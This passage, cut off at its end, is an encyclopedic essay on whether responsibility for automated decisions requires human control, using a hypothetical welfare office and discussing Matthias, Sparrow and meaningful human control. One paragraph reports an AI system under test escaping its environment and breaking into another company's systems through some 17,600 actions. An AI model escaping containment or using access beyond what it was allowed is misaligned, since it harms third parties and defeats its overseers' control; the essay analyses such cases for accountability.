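# Human control over delegated decisions, moral responsibility and justice

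## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Public bodies and companies now let computer systems make many decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or whose benefit claim succeeds. Statements on the ethics of artificial intelligence often call for human control, meaning that people must keep the final say over decisions that affect others, including the power to delegate a decision and to take it back. Supporters usually give two reasons. The first is that nobody is morally responsible for a decision that nobody controls. The second is that it is unjust to let a machine settle a person's case, because she does not get the treatment her dignity calls for. Philosophers and lawyers dispute both reasons, and it is not obvious that the two belong together.

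A compact version of the claim comes from the law firm Fieldfisher, in an undated commentary on ethical AI. It is a practitioner's essay and makes no pretence of being philosophy, but its author joins in two sentences several ideas that longer documents leave scattered. Spelled out, they form a chain of four steps:

1. Human dignity is the foundation of justice.
2. Justice with that foundation treats each person as a free agent who is both autonomous and responsible.
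3. Human beings can be morally responsible for decisions that affect others only if they keep ultimate control over them.
4. Ultimate control includes the power to decide whether, when and how to delegate a decision, and to take it back.

Here, delegating a decision means giving another person or a system the task and the authority to make it, while keeping the right to set terms and to withdraw the delegation. The delegator is whoever hands the decision over, and the decision-subject is the person the decision is about.

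The chain does not require a human to make each decision. An office that hands all its decisions to a machine still satisfies step four, as long as it chose this arrangement and can end it.

### Where the steps come from

Step one rests on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. Its preamble describes recognition of everyone's "inherent dignity" and equal rights as "the foundation of freedom, justice and peace in the world". The United Nations Charter of 1945 had reaffirmed faith in the dignity and worth of the human person, but the claim that dignity is the basis of justice came only in 1948, as Zuckert pointed out in *Human Dignity and the Basis of Justice* (2007). The preamble to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* quotes, repeats the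 1948 formula and adds that rights "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person".

Fieldfisher shortens the Declaration a little. In the preamble, the foundation is the *recognition* of dignity and rights. Recognition is something people and governments do or fail to do, so one can read the sentence as a practical claim that injustice and war follow where governments ignore people's dignity and rights. One can accept that claim without accepting that the concept of justice derives from the concept of dignity. The drafters also left dignity undefined, and *Human Dignity from an Ethical Perspective* (2026) notes that some critics have called it an "empty concept". Step one therefore has great authority but little content without a theory of dignity.

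For step two, the Fieldfisher piece cites an article by Chaïm Perelman, a Belgian philosopher of law, but the article supports that step less than one would expect. *The Safeguarding and Foundation of Human Rights* (Perelman, 1982) starts from the view that legal rights are safe only in a state of law, with an independent judiciary that applies the law in a community with common values. According to the abstract, the foundation of those rights is an individualistic philosophy that depends on respect for truth and on the individual's ability to attain it. Respect for human dignity resulted from a long historical development from that starting point.

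The citation has some basis, because an individual who can find the truth for herself is close to being a free and responsible agent. But dignity comes late in Perelman's account, as an outcome, whereas step one makes it the base. One could reconcile the two by arguing that people discovered last what justifies the rest, but Fieldfisher's author does not make that argument. The abstract also contains nothing about control over decisions or about delegating them. Fieldfisher's author attaches the footnote to the sentence about free moral agents and gives no source for the next sentence, on ultimate control. Steps three and four should therefore not be attributed to Perelman.

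Kant is a better precursor for step two. He held that human beings have dignity because they are capable of autonomy, which means giving the moral law to themselves. Caranti's *The Dignity Approach to Human Rights* draws critically on this idea that dignity rests on a capacity to find a foundation for human rights. A similar idea appears throughout the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), which is also the fullest source for the second half of the chain. The Group is an independent body that has advised the European Commission since 1991, as TU Delft's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* explains. The statement expresses its members' own opinion and is not an official Commission position, but the Commission announced in March 2018, in a notice reposted by Wired-Gov, that its guidelines on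 AI would build on the statement.

The Group defined autonomy as the capacity of human persons to legislate for themselves, and concluded that "autonomous" is the wrong word for any machine, however advanced. It also held that the ability and willingness to take and attribute moral responsibility is part of the conception of the person on which moral, social and legal institutions rest. This is roughly step two of the argument, with more support than the reference to Perelman provides.

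Their wording is less consistent on step three. They reported a broad consensus, in the debates on autonomous weapons and self-driving vehicles, that "meaningful human control" (control that keeps a system's behaviour responsive to human reasons and traceable to a person fit to answer for it) is essential for moral responsibility, which means that no one is responsible without it. But in the same paragraph they wrote that humans should ultimately remain in control "and thus be morally responsible", which suggests that control is enough to make someone responsible. The chain needs only the weaker claim, that control is necessary. The stronger claim, that control is enough, would have the odd consequence that an organisation could make any employee responsible for a machine's output by giving her a button that stops the machine.

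Step four appears in the statement almost word for word. The Group required that people be able to choose "whether, when and how to delegate" to such systems. Unlike the law firm's version, it also required the systems to be transparent and predictable, because otherwise users could not intervene or terminate them when morally required. The Group derived both requirements from the freedom of human beings to set their own standards and live by them. That derivation works most easily where a person delegates her own affairs, say by letting a program manage her diary, because she is then both the delegator and the person affected. In a public office these are different people, so it takes further argument to connect the decision-subject's dignity in step one with the delegator's control in step four.

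The Group also reached its conclusion by a shorter argument that does not involve responsibility. Its members argued that human dignity requires that meaningful human intervention be possible in matters that concern human beings, and that it is therefore wrong to manage and decide about people as one manages objects or data. Someone could accept this argument and reject step three, or the reverse.

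The Fieldfisher essay ends with a milder demand than the chain suggests. It draws a comparison with equity, the body of rules that English judges developed to soften the injustices of applying the law strictly. Applying an algorithm strictly to data may likewise produce results that a human decision-maker would not have permitted. Where that can happen, there is an argument against delegating, "or at the very least" for making the decision easy enough to challenge. This fallback is much weaker than ultimate control, because a right of appeal lets the person affected reopen her own case but leaves the delegation in place.

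### A welfare office and a wrong refusal

Suppose a welfare office receives 10,000 claims a month and hands the decisions to a model, a computer program that has learned from past cases which claims to grant. This counts as delegation because the model's output stands as the office's decision unless somebody changes it. A caseworker who uses software to add up a claimant's income, and then decides the claim herself, has delegated only the arithmetic.

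The model gets two per cent of its decisions wrong, or 200 a month, including both mistaken grants and mistaken refusals. The example leaves open whether human caseworkers would have made fewer mistakes. One officer, who has 160 working hours a month, can override the model, which means reversing or replacing an individual decision, but she cannot end the arrangement. The head of the office has the power to reclaim, which means ending the delegation and having the office's staff decide claims again.

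The officer's time limits her power in practice. She has 9,600 minutes a month for 10,000 files, so looking at every one would allow just under 58 seconds for each and leave no time for anything else. If a careful reading takes half an hour, she can read 320 files a month. If she picked them at random, they would contain on average six or seven of the 200 wrong decisions.

One of the 200 concerns a woman who meets every condition for the benefit. The model outputs a refusal, and the letter goes out without anyone in the office having opened her file. Who is responsible for this, and what was she owed?

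### What "responsible" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several senses. The European Group on Ethics listed five, which match distinctions that philosophers and lawyers commonly draw.

*Causal responsibility* means having brought something about. A storm can be causally responsible for a flood. The model's output and the head's choice to install the model both helped cause the refusal.

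*Role responsibility* consists of the duties that come with a position, and people have it before anything goes wrong. The officer has a duty to review files, and the head to see that the office decides claims properly.

*Answerability* means that others can properly demand that a person explain and justify what happened, whether or not that person is to blame. The Group called this accountability, the obligation to provide an account. If the claimant asks the head why nobody read her file, he owes her a reply, and he may have a good one.

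*Blameworthiness* is being a fitting target of blame or resentment. The Group used the philosopher P. F. Strawson's term "reactive attitudes" here, meaning responses such as resentment and gratitude to other people's good or ill will.

*Liability* is the obligation to compensate for damage. The law often imposes it without fault, as when an employer must pay for harm an employee caused at work.

One of these five kinds of responsibility can easily be present without another. The office may have to pay the claimant her arrears (liability) although nobody there did anything that merits resentment (blameworthiness). The officer may have failed in a duty (role) without affecting any claim (cause). When somebody says that "nobody is responsible" for the refusal, usually at least one of the five is still present, so it helps to ask which are absent.

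The Group was careless on this point. It wrote that moral responsibility, "in whatever sense", cannot shift to technology, a few lines after listing causality as one of the senses, and a model can obviously be a cause. The Group probably meant causing something for reasons, as an agent does, and on that reading the sentence is defensible. A weaker claim is enough for liability. A program owns nothing, so some person or body has to pay.

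### Control and knowledge

Step three draws on a much older idea about when it is fair to hold people responsible. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle named two things that make an action involuntary, force and ignorance, and most later accounts include a condition corresponding to each. On these accounts, a person is responsible for something only if she had suitable control over it (the control condition) and knew, or could have known, what she was doing and what might follow (the knowledge condition). The Group used the same two conditions when it inferred a need for "control over and knowledge about" autonomous systems from human responsibility.

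The two conditions matter more for some of the five senses of responsibility than for others. Causal responsibility requires neither. Liability need not require either, since a legislature may decide that the party who profits from an activity should pay for its accidents. Blameworthiness seems to require both, because it is hard to resent someone for what she could neither prevent nor foresee. Answerability is disputed. A minister may have to explain to parliament an error that a junior official made without her knowledge, and people disagree about whether this is real moral responsibility or only a useful convention. Step three is therefore strongest as a claim about blame and weakest as a claim about compensation, and much of the disagreement over it concerns the senses in between, such as answerability.

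A further complication is that a person always has control over, or knowledge of, something in particular. The officer had control over the refusal in the sense that she could have reversed it with a few keystrokes, but she did not know about it. It is less clear whether she could have known. She could have opened the file, but it was one of 10,000, and with 58 seconds for each she might still have missed the mistake.

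The head of the office is in nearly the opposite position. He did not know that this claimant existed, but he knew, or could have found out, that about 200 decisions a month would be wrong, and he could have hired more reviewers or kept the decisions with his staff. He meets both conditions of responsibility for the arrangement. One of the main disagreements between defenders and critics of step three is whether someone responsible for an arrangement is also responsible for each harm it predictably produces.

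### When one person delegates to another

People have delegated decisions to each other for as long as there have been households and governments. Comparing that with delegation to a machine shows what changes when the delegate is not a person.

Fieldfisher mentions the example of an electrician. A householder who hires one probably does not ask how he is fixing the wiring, so long as it works correctly and safely. The electrician chooses the method and so takes on the duty to do the work properly. If he leaves a live wire exposed, he is to blame. The householder still has some duties. She should pick somebody competent, tell him about any damp wall she knows of, and stop him if she sees smoke. If a guest gets a shock, the guest may fairly ask her whom she hired and why.

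Delegation works in much the same way in an office. If the head had given the claims to a human caseworker, she would have taken on the task, the authority to decide and the duty to read each file carefully. The head would have kept the power to set terms, supervise her and take the work back, and he would still have had to answer for choosing her and for how much work he gave her. Delegation of this kind makes a second person responsible without reducing the delegator's responsibility in proportion to what the delegate takes on. If the caseworker carelessly refused a claim, both would have to answer to the claimant, the caseworker for her reasoning and the head for the caseworker.

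When a decision is delegated to a model, the task passes to the model and so, in practice, does the authority, since the output takes effect unless somebody intervenes. But the model is not a second person who can share responsibility, because it has no duties of office and it makes no sense to resent it. In Fieldfisher's commentary, accountability is perhaps the whole difference between human and machine decisions. Subconscious influences can make people's reasoning as opaque as a program's, but a human being "always remains accountable" for a decision and an AI does not. The share of responsibility that a caseworker would have borne must therefore either stay with the people who put the model to use or go to nobody.

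Responsibility may also go to the wrong person. The European Group on Ethics asked whether human beings would end up as moral "crumple zones", there only to absorb liability, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The officer with 160 hours a month is an obvious candidate because her name is on the override procedure. It would suit everyone above her to treat her ability to reverse any decision as control over all of them.

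Few would dispute that the claimant was owed the benefit, with arrears, and a way to get the mistake corrected. Perhaps she was also owed reasons for the refusal and notice that a model had produced it; the Group thought that dignity limits what algorithms may determine about people, especially without their knowledge. A stronger view is that a human being should have considered her case before anyone refused it. The comparison with the caseworker makes that view harder to assess. If a tired caseworker had made the same mistake, the claimant would have lost the same money, and the office would owe her the same correction. Anyone who thinks that the use of the model wronged her in some further way has to say what that wrong was, and whether the office also did it to the 9,800 people whose claims the model decided correctly.

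## The case that responsibility requires retained control

People who think that responsibility requires control can accept that the head of the welfare office is responsible for using the model, but still deny that he is to blame for the woman being refused. Blame is a burden, and it seems unjust to place it on someone for an outcome they could not control. On this view, no one is to blame for an outcome that was outside everyone's control, however bad it is.

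### Matthias's argument from learning machines

Matthias gave the classic version of this argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from ordinary machines, where it seems fair to hold whoever had control responsible. The buyer can learn from the operating manual how the machine will behave, which gives her control over it and makes her responsible for what it does from then on. Similarly, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody who lights a candle expects an explosion.

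Matthias argued that machines that learn break this pattern. Spelled out, his argument runs as follows:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. Some machines change their own rules of behaviour while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what they do in a particular case.
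3. Nobody else has more control over these machines than the manufacturer and the operator.
4. So these machines do some things for which it is not just to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias left the third premise unstated. He added that society will not give up such machines, because tasks like traffic control and planetary exploration are too complex for simpler programs. He therefore expected the gap to widen.

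He spent most of the paper on premise 2, describing how programmers have gradually lost control. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect and correct every instruction, so its errors are hers. With an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, she may not know how the program will search through them, but she can still read them. A neural network has no rules to read, only a large table of numerical weights, so she has to infer what it has learned by giving it test cases. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error while it works, so she has no stable version to test and has to permit the mistakes it learns from. In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution writes the program. A robot or software agent may also act where its maker cannot observe it, and she then learns of a fault too late to step in.

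One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the optimum in the long run, but still have had no way to predict or prevent this delay.

The welfare model belongs somewhere in the middle of this series. It learned its criteria from past cases, so nobody wrote them down. But if the office stops training the model before using it, the model will treat the same file the same way in June as in May, and staff can test it on as many invented claimants as they like. That gives the office more control than the lift allows. If the office instead lets the model retrain itself every night on the latest decisions, it loses much of that control.

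An obvious objection is that the head of the office knew the error rate. Matthias replied in a footnote that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". That seems right about the single refusal, since knowing the rate did not help the head pick the woman's file out of 10,000. It is much less convincing about the 200 mistakes taken together, because the head could have reduced their number. Matthias partly conceded this in another footnote, where he allowed that a manufacturer who does not properly advertise the dangers of its lifts might be responsible for selling them, but called that "a different point".

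A responsibility gap is also not obviously a problem. Matthias described a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible for the loss, and society bears the cost. He saw nothing wrong with this. He worried that learning machines would make such cases common enough to threaten the consistency of our moral framework and the foundation of liability in law. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but the legal worry is weak because legislatures often impose liability without control. The moral worry is stronger. People can accept an occasional harm that is nobody's fault, but it is harder to accept an office that knowingly produces 200 such harms every month.

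### Sparrow's process of elimination

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a more drastic conclusion than Matthias because he added the premise that in a just war somebody must be responsible for the deaths. He held that this is the least respect one side owes the other, and that an army that kills without it treats its enemies "like vermin". He also held that relatives of the dead have a right to know who decided on the killing and why. Sparrow allowed for accidents but thought it unethical to use any kind of weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

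Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asked whom a court should try when an artificial intelligence does it.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes on the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that its programmers neither encouraged nor foresaw. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

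Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and she answers for the people they kill. Sparrow thought this analogy good enough for the autonomous weapons of his day, but not for a machine that really chooses its own targets. The officer's orders would influence what such a machine does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame her.

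The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argued that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. The machine's suffering would have to matter so much to us that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place. Sparrow did not believe that any machine would ever meet this standard.

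Sparrow compared the result with the use of child soldiers. Children act on their own initiative, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children do not understand enough to be held responsible. He expected intelligent weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. Using such weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they kill, because nobody is held responsible for their deaths, or to the officer who is blamed for something she did not control.

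The reasoning that excuses the commander is hard to apply to a welfare office because it depends on a machine that chooses in a fairly strong sense. Sparrow admitted that the sense in which such a machine "could" choose a different target remains "somewhat mysterious". The welfare model has nothing like aims of its own. Its wrong refusals are more like shells that land off target, and on Sparrow's own reasoning about artillery the head of the office should answer for them. His list of those who might be responsible also leaves out the army as a body, which is strange because people often blame armies and governments. Extending his added premise from killing to benefits also requires an argument, although a person who loses her income has some claim to know who decided that and why.

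Sparrow's doubts about human approval apply more easily to the welfare office. He thought that requiring an operator to approve each attack would avoid the problem until the speed of combat made this impractical. But he also described fighter pilots whose computers turn raw sensor data into icons marked as friend or foe. Although the pilot makes the final decision, the machine supplies the grounds for it. The welfare officer is in the same position if she sees only a line reading "income evidence incomplete". *Designing for Responsibility* (Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa, 2022) describes officials who depend on a system in this way and cannot justify departing from its output because they have no independent means of contesting it.

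### Meaningful human control

These arguments pose a problem for the claim that humans must keep ultimate control. The head of the office has ultimate control because he can switch the machine off, but that power does not help him foresee what it will do while it is on. He therefore still lacks control over the refusal by the standard of Matthias's premise 1. Defenders of the claim need a notion of control that is stronger than an off switch but does not require people to predict every output.

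The weapons debate had reached a consensus on "meaningful human control" but left the phrase vague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply an account of it. According to Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, the term is meant to pick out the right kind of control to avoid responsibility gaps. A human's presence is not enough, since she may have nothing to do except press a button when a light comes on.

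Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their starting point from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility is compatibilist, which means that on their view people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has prior causes. What a responsible person needs is *guidance control*, which has two parts:

- The process that led to her action must be responsive to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, it would recognise the reason and act on it in a good range of circumstances. A man with agoraphobia who sees that he ought to go out and help somebody in the street, but finds himself unable to, does not meet this condition.
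- The process must be her own. Brainwashing fails here, because somebody else installed the process. A person makes a process her own by taking responsibility for it. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she knows that she is relying on chance and must accept that others will hold her to the result.

The part about reasons concerns how the actual process would react in other circumstances. The person need not have been able to bring those circumstances about, which also matters for Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments about people who could not have acted otherwise. Matthias cited the same book by Fischer and Ravizza for the idea that responsibility requires control "in a suitable sense", but his premise 1 is stricter than their theory because it requires a choice between available alternatives. Someone who accepts guidance control can therefore reject that premise.

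Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's main innovation was to let the process extend beyond one person's mind. When people act through a machine, the process includes the machine. The people and the software together have to meet versions of the two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

#### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The word comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false. Suppose someone sees Federer win Wimbledon on television and concludes that he is this year's champion. He is, but the match she saw was last year's final. She is right by luck, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost this year.

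The test for machines is counterfactual in the same way. For the welfare office, it is roughly that the model grants a claim when the claimant qualifies, that it would refuse the claim if she did not, and that both would remain true for claimants quite unlike those in the past cases.

A model with an excellent record can still fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and sorted new pictures without a mistake. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the output depended on the snow. The classifier would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Something similar could explain the wrong refusal. Perhaps nearly everyone who qualified in the past had enclosed a letter from an employer, and the model's output depends on the letter. The woman is self-employed and has no such letter, so the model could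 wrongly refuse her and still be right 98 per cent of the time.

The two authors allowed that a probabilistic system can satisfy the tracking condition if it is reliable enough for its purpose. Whether a system with a two per cent error rate qualifies therefore depends partly on why the errors occur. People can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. For example, the authors suggested separate lanes for automated cars that cannot safely deal with cyclists. The office could similarly send every claim from a self-employed person to a caseworker.

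#### Tracing

Tracing begins from a common judgement about drunk drivers. At the moment of the crash the driver is in no state to control the car, but he is responsible because he chose to drink earlier, knowing he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this to groups. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame or resent her for those effects.

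In their military example of failure, the programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that commanders will make the morally relevant decisions about its use. The commanders know that those decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. In the welfare office, the supplier's engineers might know that the model does badly with self-employed people but assume that the office checks those files. The head might know that claimants will blame him but assume that the model works. Together they know everything that matters, but no single person knows enough to meet the condition.

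The condition also creates duties before anything goes wrong. Sattlegger and colleagues applied van den Hoven's earlier work on such duties to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a self-learning system assessed applications by several dozen indicators, including income and citizenship. Unfounded fraud investigations followed, families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and the government eventually resigned. They argue that an official should rely on such a system only after inquiring whether it is acceptable, and that the more harm a mistake could do, the more thorough the inquiry should be. Designers must make that inquiry possible. An officer with 58 seconds for each file cannot do it while she works, so somebody has to do it before the files reach her.

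#### Meeting one condition without the other

Suppose a research group built the welfare program as a demonstration and never expected anyone to use it on real claims. The office installs it, and its decisions follow the benefit rules even in unusual cases, so it meets the tracking condition. It fails the tracing condition because the people who understand the program don't realize that anyone might blame them for a refusal, and the head, who would have to answer for it, doesn't understand the program. Nobody has meaningful control, even though no claimant has lost any money.

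The reverse case is harder to construct. Suppose the head has read a report on the employer's letters. He knows what will happen to self-employed claimants and that they will rightly resent him, but he uses the model anyway because it is cheap. His case satisfies tracing but not tracking, if the relevant reasons are those in the benefit rules. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discussed a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and they held that her case satisfies both conditions because the weapon responds to her own bad reasons. By the same logic, the head's case also satisfies tracking, because the model responds to his wish to save money.

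The framework leaves open whose reasons count, as its two authors acknowledged. They also insisted that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. In any case, the head is plainly to blame. This suggests that whether someone is blameworthy depends mostly on tracing, while tracking matters more for what happens to claimants.

#### Near and distant reasons

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) worked out the tracking condition for cars that can switch between human and automated driving. They sorted reasons by their distance from the action, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Near ("proximal") reasons bear on one narrow act, such as braking now, while distant ("distal") reasons are broader and more lasting, and include plans, values and institutional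 norms. A car may respond to every reason to brake, merge or give way but not to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

The distinction explains a complaint about offices that the simple test misses. A model might correctly detect that a form lacks a signature and refuse the claim. If the rules require a signature, the model has responded to the near reason. But the benefit exists to get money to people who need it, and a caseworker with that purpose in mind would have phoned the claimant. Missing signatures were among the minor errors for which Dutch families had to repay large sums.

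Distant reasons matter more as systems take longer sequences of actions without supervision. Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", in which people set an agent's rules and values in advance and revise them afterwards. They also propose that whoever does this should answer for the results, even if they are not at fault.

### Control over what to delegate

A simpler approach places human control in the choice to delegate. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) quotes the principle on human control from the 23 Asilomar principles for AI: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The principle also requires that delegation serve objectives humans have chosen. It is close to the European Group on Ethics' formula of "whether, when and how", but does not require that people be able to end the delegation.

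*AI4People* (Floridi et al., 2018) proposes a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. They may give up a decision for an overriding reason, such as efficacy, but they can always take it back. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence similarly allows people to cede control in limited contexts, but the decision to cede it remains theirs, and an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. It adds that, as a rule, people should not cede decisions about life and death.

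The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that it is unclear what would violate the Asilomar principle. People build every AI system, so in some sense they have delegated to it whatever it decides. He took the principle to mean that people should consciously choose which decisions a machine makes. They need not choose where a walking robot puts each foot, as long as they have decided to leave that to the robot. He was more worried about flexible systems with open-ended tasks. An employee told to "go figure it out" knows without further instruction that murder is not an option, but Greene asked how people could delegate anything to a machine without delegating everything.

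The head of the welfare office easily meets all three standards if a benefit office counts as a limited context. He chose the delegation and its purpose, and he can end it. But that does not settle whether he is to blame for the refusal. Deciding that would require some limit on what he may delegate.

Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, proposed one. He sorted machine decisions into three types, which he illustrated with a photograph of a man:

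- *Descriptive* decisions report what is there, such as a man, a black bag or an indoor scene.
- *Thick evaluative* decisions mix description with judgement, as when a system labels the man "suspicious" or "dangerous".
- *Thin evaluative* decisions judge with almost no description, as when it labels him "bad".

Robbins would restrict machines to descriptive decisions. A system may report that a man is alone and loitering, which a person can check if necessary, and a person then decides whether that is suspicious. If the machine made this evaluative decision, people would lose control over which facts justify calling someone suspicious, and if the machine were opaque, they might never learn what those facts were.

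In the welfare office, the model could report that a file contains no payslip after March, but not that the claimant is uncooperative. This would help with errors like the one about the employer's letter, because a caseworker who read "no employer's letter, registered as self-employed" would see that the missing letter was irrelevant. It would also be expensive. If a caseworker needed ten minutes to reach a decision from the model's report, 10,000 claims would take about 1,667 hours a month, or more than ten full-time officers instead of one. The line between fact and judgement is also not always clear. Benefit rules contain phrases such as "reasonable efforts to find work", and someone must choose which facts in a file the model reports, which itself requires judgement about what matters.

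*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023), a competition essay, argues that computers should make only *derivative* decisions, which apply terms someone else has set, as a referee does. People should make the *original* decisions that set those terms, as a sport's governing body does when it writes the rules. Alrawashdeh gives the example of an emergency department nurse who follows the hospital's guidelines and gives low priority to a young woman with chest pain, who has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, because the nurse applied them correctly. If a computer had written them, nobody would be responsible, in her view, because a computer does not grasp moral reasons and cannot be a fitting target of resentment.

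Robbins and Alrawashdeh would disagree about a university that uses a model to pick the applicants who best fit its criteria. Alrawashdeh counts this choice as derivative when a tutor makes it, so it seems a computer could make it too. Robbins would rule out using the model if the criteria included something like "promising".

Alrawashdeh's distinction fits the wrong refusal less well. She looked past the nurse because he applied the guidelines correctly, but the welfare model misapplied the rules, since the woman met every condition. A nurse who misapplied the rules would be to blame. When a computer misapplies them, it cannot bear responsibility, and the legislators are not responsible either, because their rules were fine. Any system that learns from past cases raises a further problem. Officially it applies the legislature's criteria, but in fact it applies criteria that it extracted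 from the data and that nobody chose. That looks like an original decision, even though everyone in the office thinks of it as derivative. Alrawashdeh's closing requirement is more useful here. It allows a computer to make a decision only if the decision traces back to a person who is willing to take responsibility for what the computer does.

### A gap in responsibility or in control?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think the debate started from the wrong problem. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that there are no such cases. Sometimes what happened was an accident, as with Matthias's vehicle on Mars, so no blame is missing. In other cases someone is indirectly to blame, like the drunk driver, because she could have prevented the harm earlier.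 On this view, philosophers find gaps because they look only at the moment of the harm.

There is instead, they say, a *control gap*, which arises when an agent causes things to happen without the moral control it ought to have or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The welfare model determines whether people receive money but lacks this ability, so the gap exists in all 10,000 decisions, including the 9,800 correct ones. The gap matters because it exposes claimants to a risk that may be morally unacceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue for a duty to close such gaps until the risk is acceptable, and they list four ways to do so: moral agency for the artificial agent, meaningful human control, safety engineering and social control.

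Matthias holds that a person without control is not responsible, but Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that people may be to blame because they allowed control to lapse when they could have kept it. The head who installs a model without finding out how it treats self-employed people cannot excuse himself by saying that he had no control over the refusal. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can still keep the control condition, since indirect blame depends on control that somebody had earlier.

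An earlier paper, *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), provides a basis for a reply by distinguishing gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. It rejects both the "fatalism" that treats the gap as intractable and the "deflationism" that dismisses it as a false problem. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks state that the gaps they deny concern blame. Even if they are right, nobody in the office may be able to explain to the woman why the model refused her claim, and that is a failure of accountability whether or not anyone is to blame. The more recent *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) criticises the old concept but does not discard it, dividing it instead into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

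The reply works best for answerability. On blame, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more convincing when somebody could have found the fault in time, as the head could have by testing the model on invented self-employed claimants. It is less clear what they should say about a careful office that tested the model thoroughly, hired enough reviewers and still refused a claim it should have granted. They would presumably call that an accident. A defender of Matthias will answer that an office that keeps using the model, knowing such accidents will happen every month, is not in the same position as the technician in the sandstorm.

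## The case that responsibility survives without control of each decision

People often answer for things they did not control when they happened. An editor answers for a reporter's mistake, and a parent for a window her child broke. If these practices make sense, the head of the welfare office can be responsible for the wrong refusal even though he never saw the file and could not have predicted what the model would do with it. He could be held responsible on several grounds, but some support much weaker conclusions than others.

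### Tracing the refusal to the choice to deploy

The most direct ground for responsibility is that the head chose to use the model. Meaningful human control already relies on tracing responsibility to earlier human choices like this one, and tracing can work even when a machine acts alone for days. In July 2026 an autonomous system that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the system's actions. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out that no human directed the individual steps, but human choices defined the episode. OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had made it less likely to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed. In DeBardeleben's view, people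 who say the model "went rogue" locate accountability in the wrong place.

The head knew that about 200 decisions a month would be wrong. Matthias would object that the head could not pick the woman's file out of 10,000, but nobody excuses a drunk driver because he could not have named his victim. He knows, or should know, that he may hit somebody. If it is enough for the driver to foresee the kind of harm, it should be enough for the head.

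The comparison is also weaker because the driver should not have been driving, whereas the head may have been right to install the model. Suppose his caseworkers used to get 300 claims a month wrong, and the model cut that number by a third. Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice does not make that choice any worse. If the head was at fault when he installed the model, he is to blame for the refusals that predictably followed. Otherwise, he helped cause the refusal and can be asked about it, but he has done nothing to deserve blame.

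### Negligence in selecting, testing and supervising

Whether the head is to blame therefore depends largely on whether he was careless. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, agrees with Schulzke (2013) that commanders are to blame if they give an autonomous weapon inadequate rules of engagement, fail to ensure that soldiers can use it safely, or use it in an unjust conflict, but not merely because they are in command.

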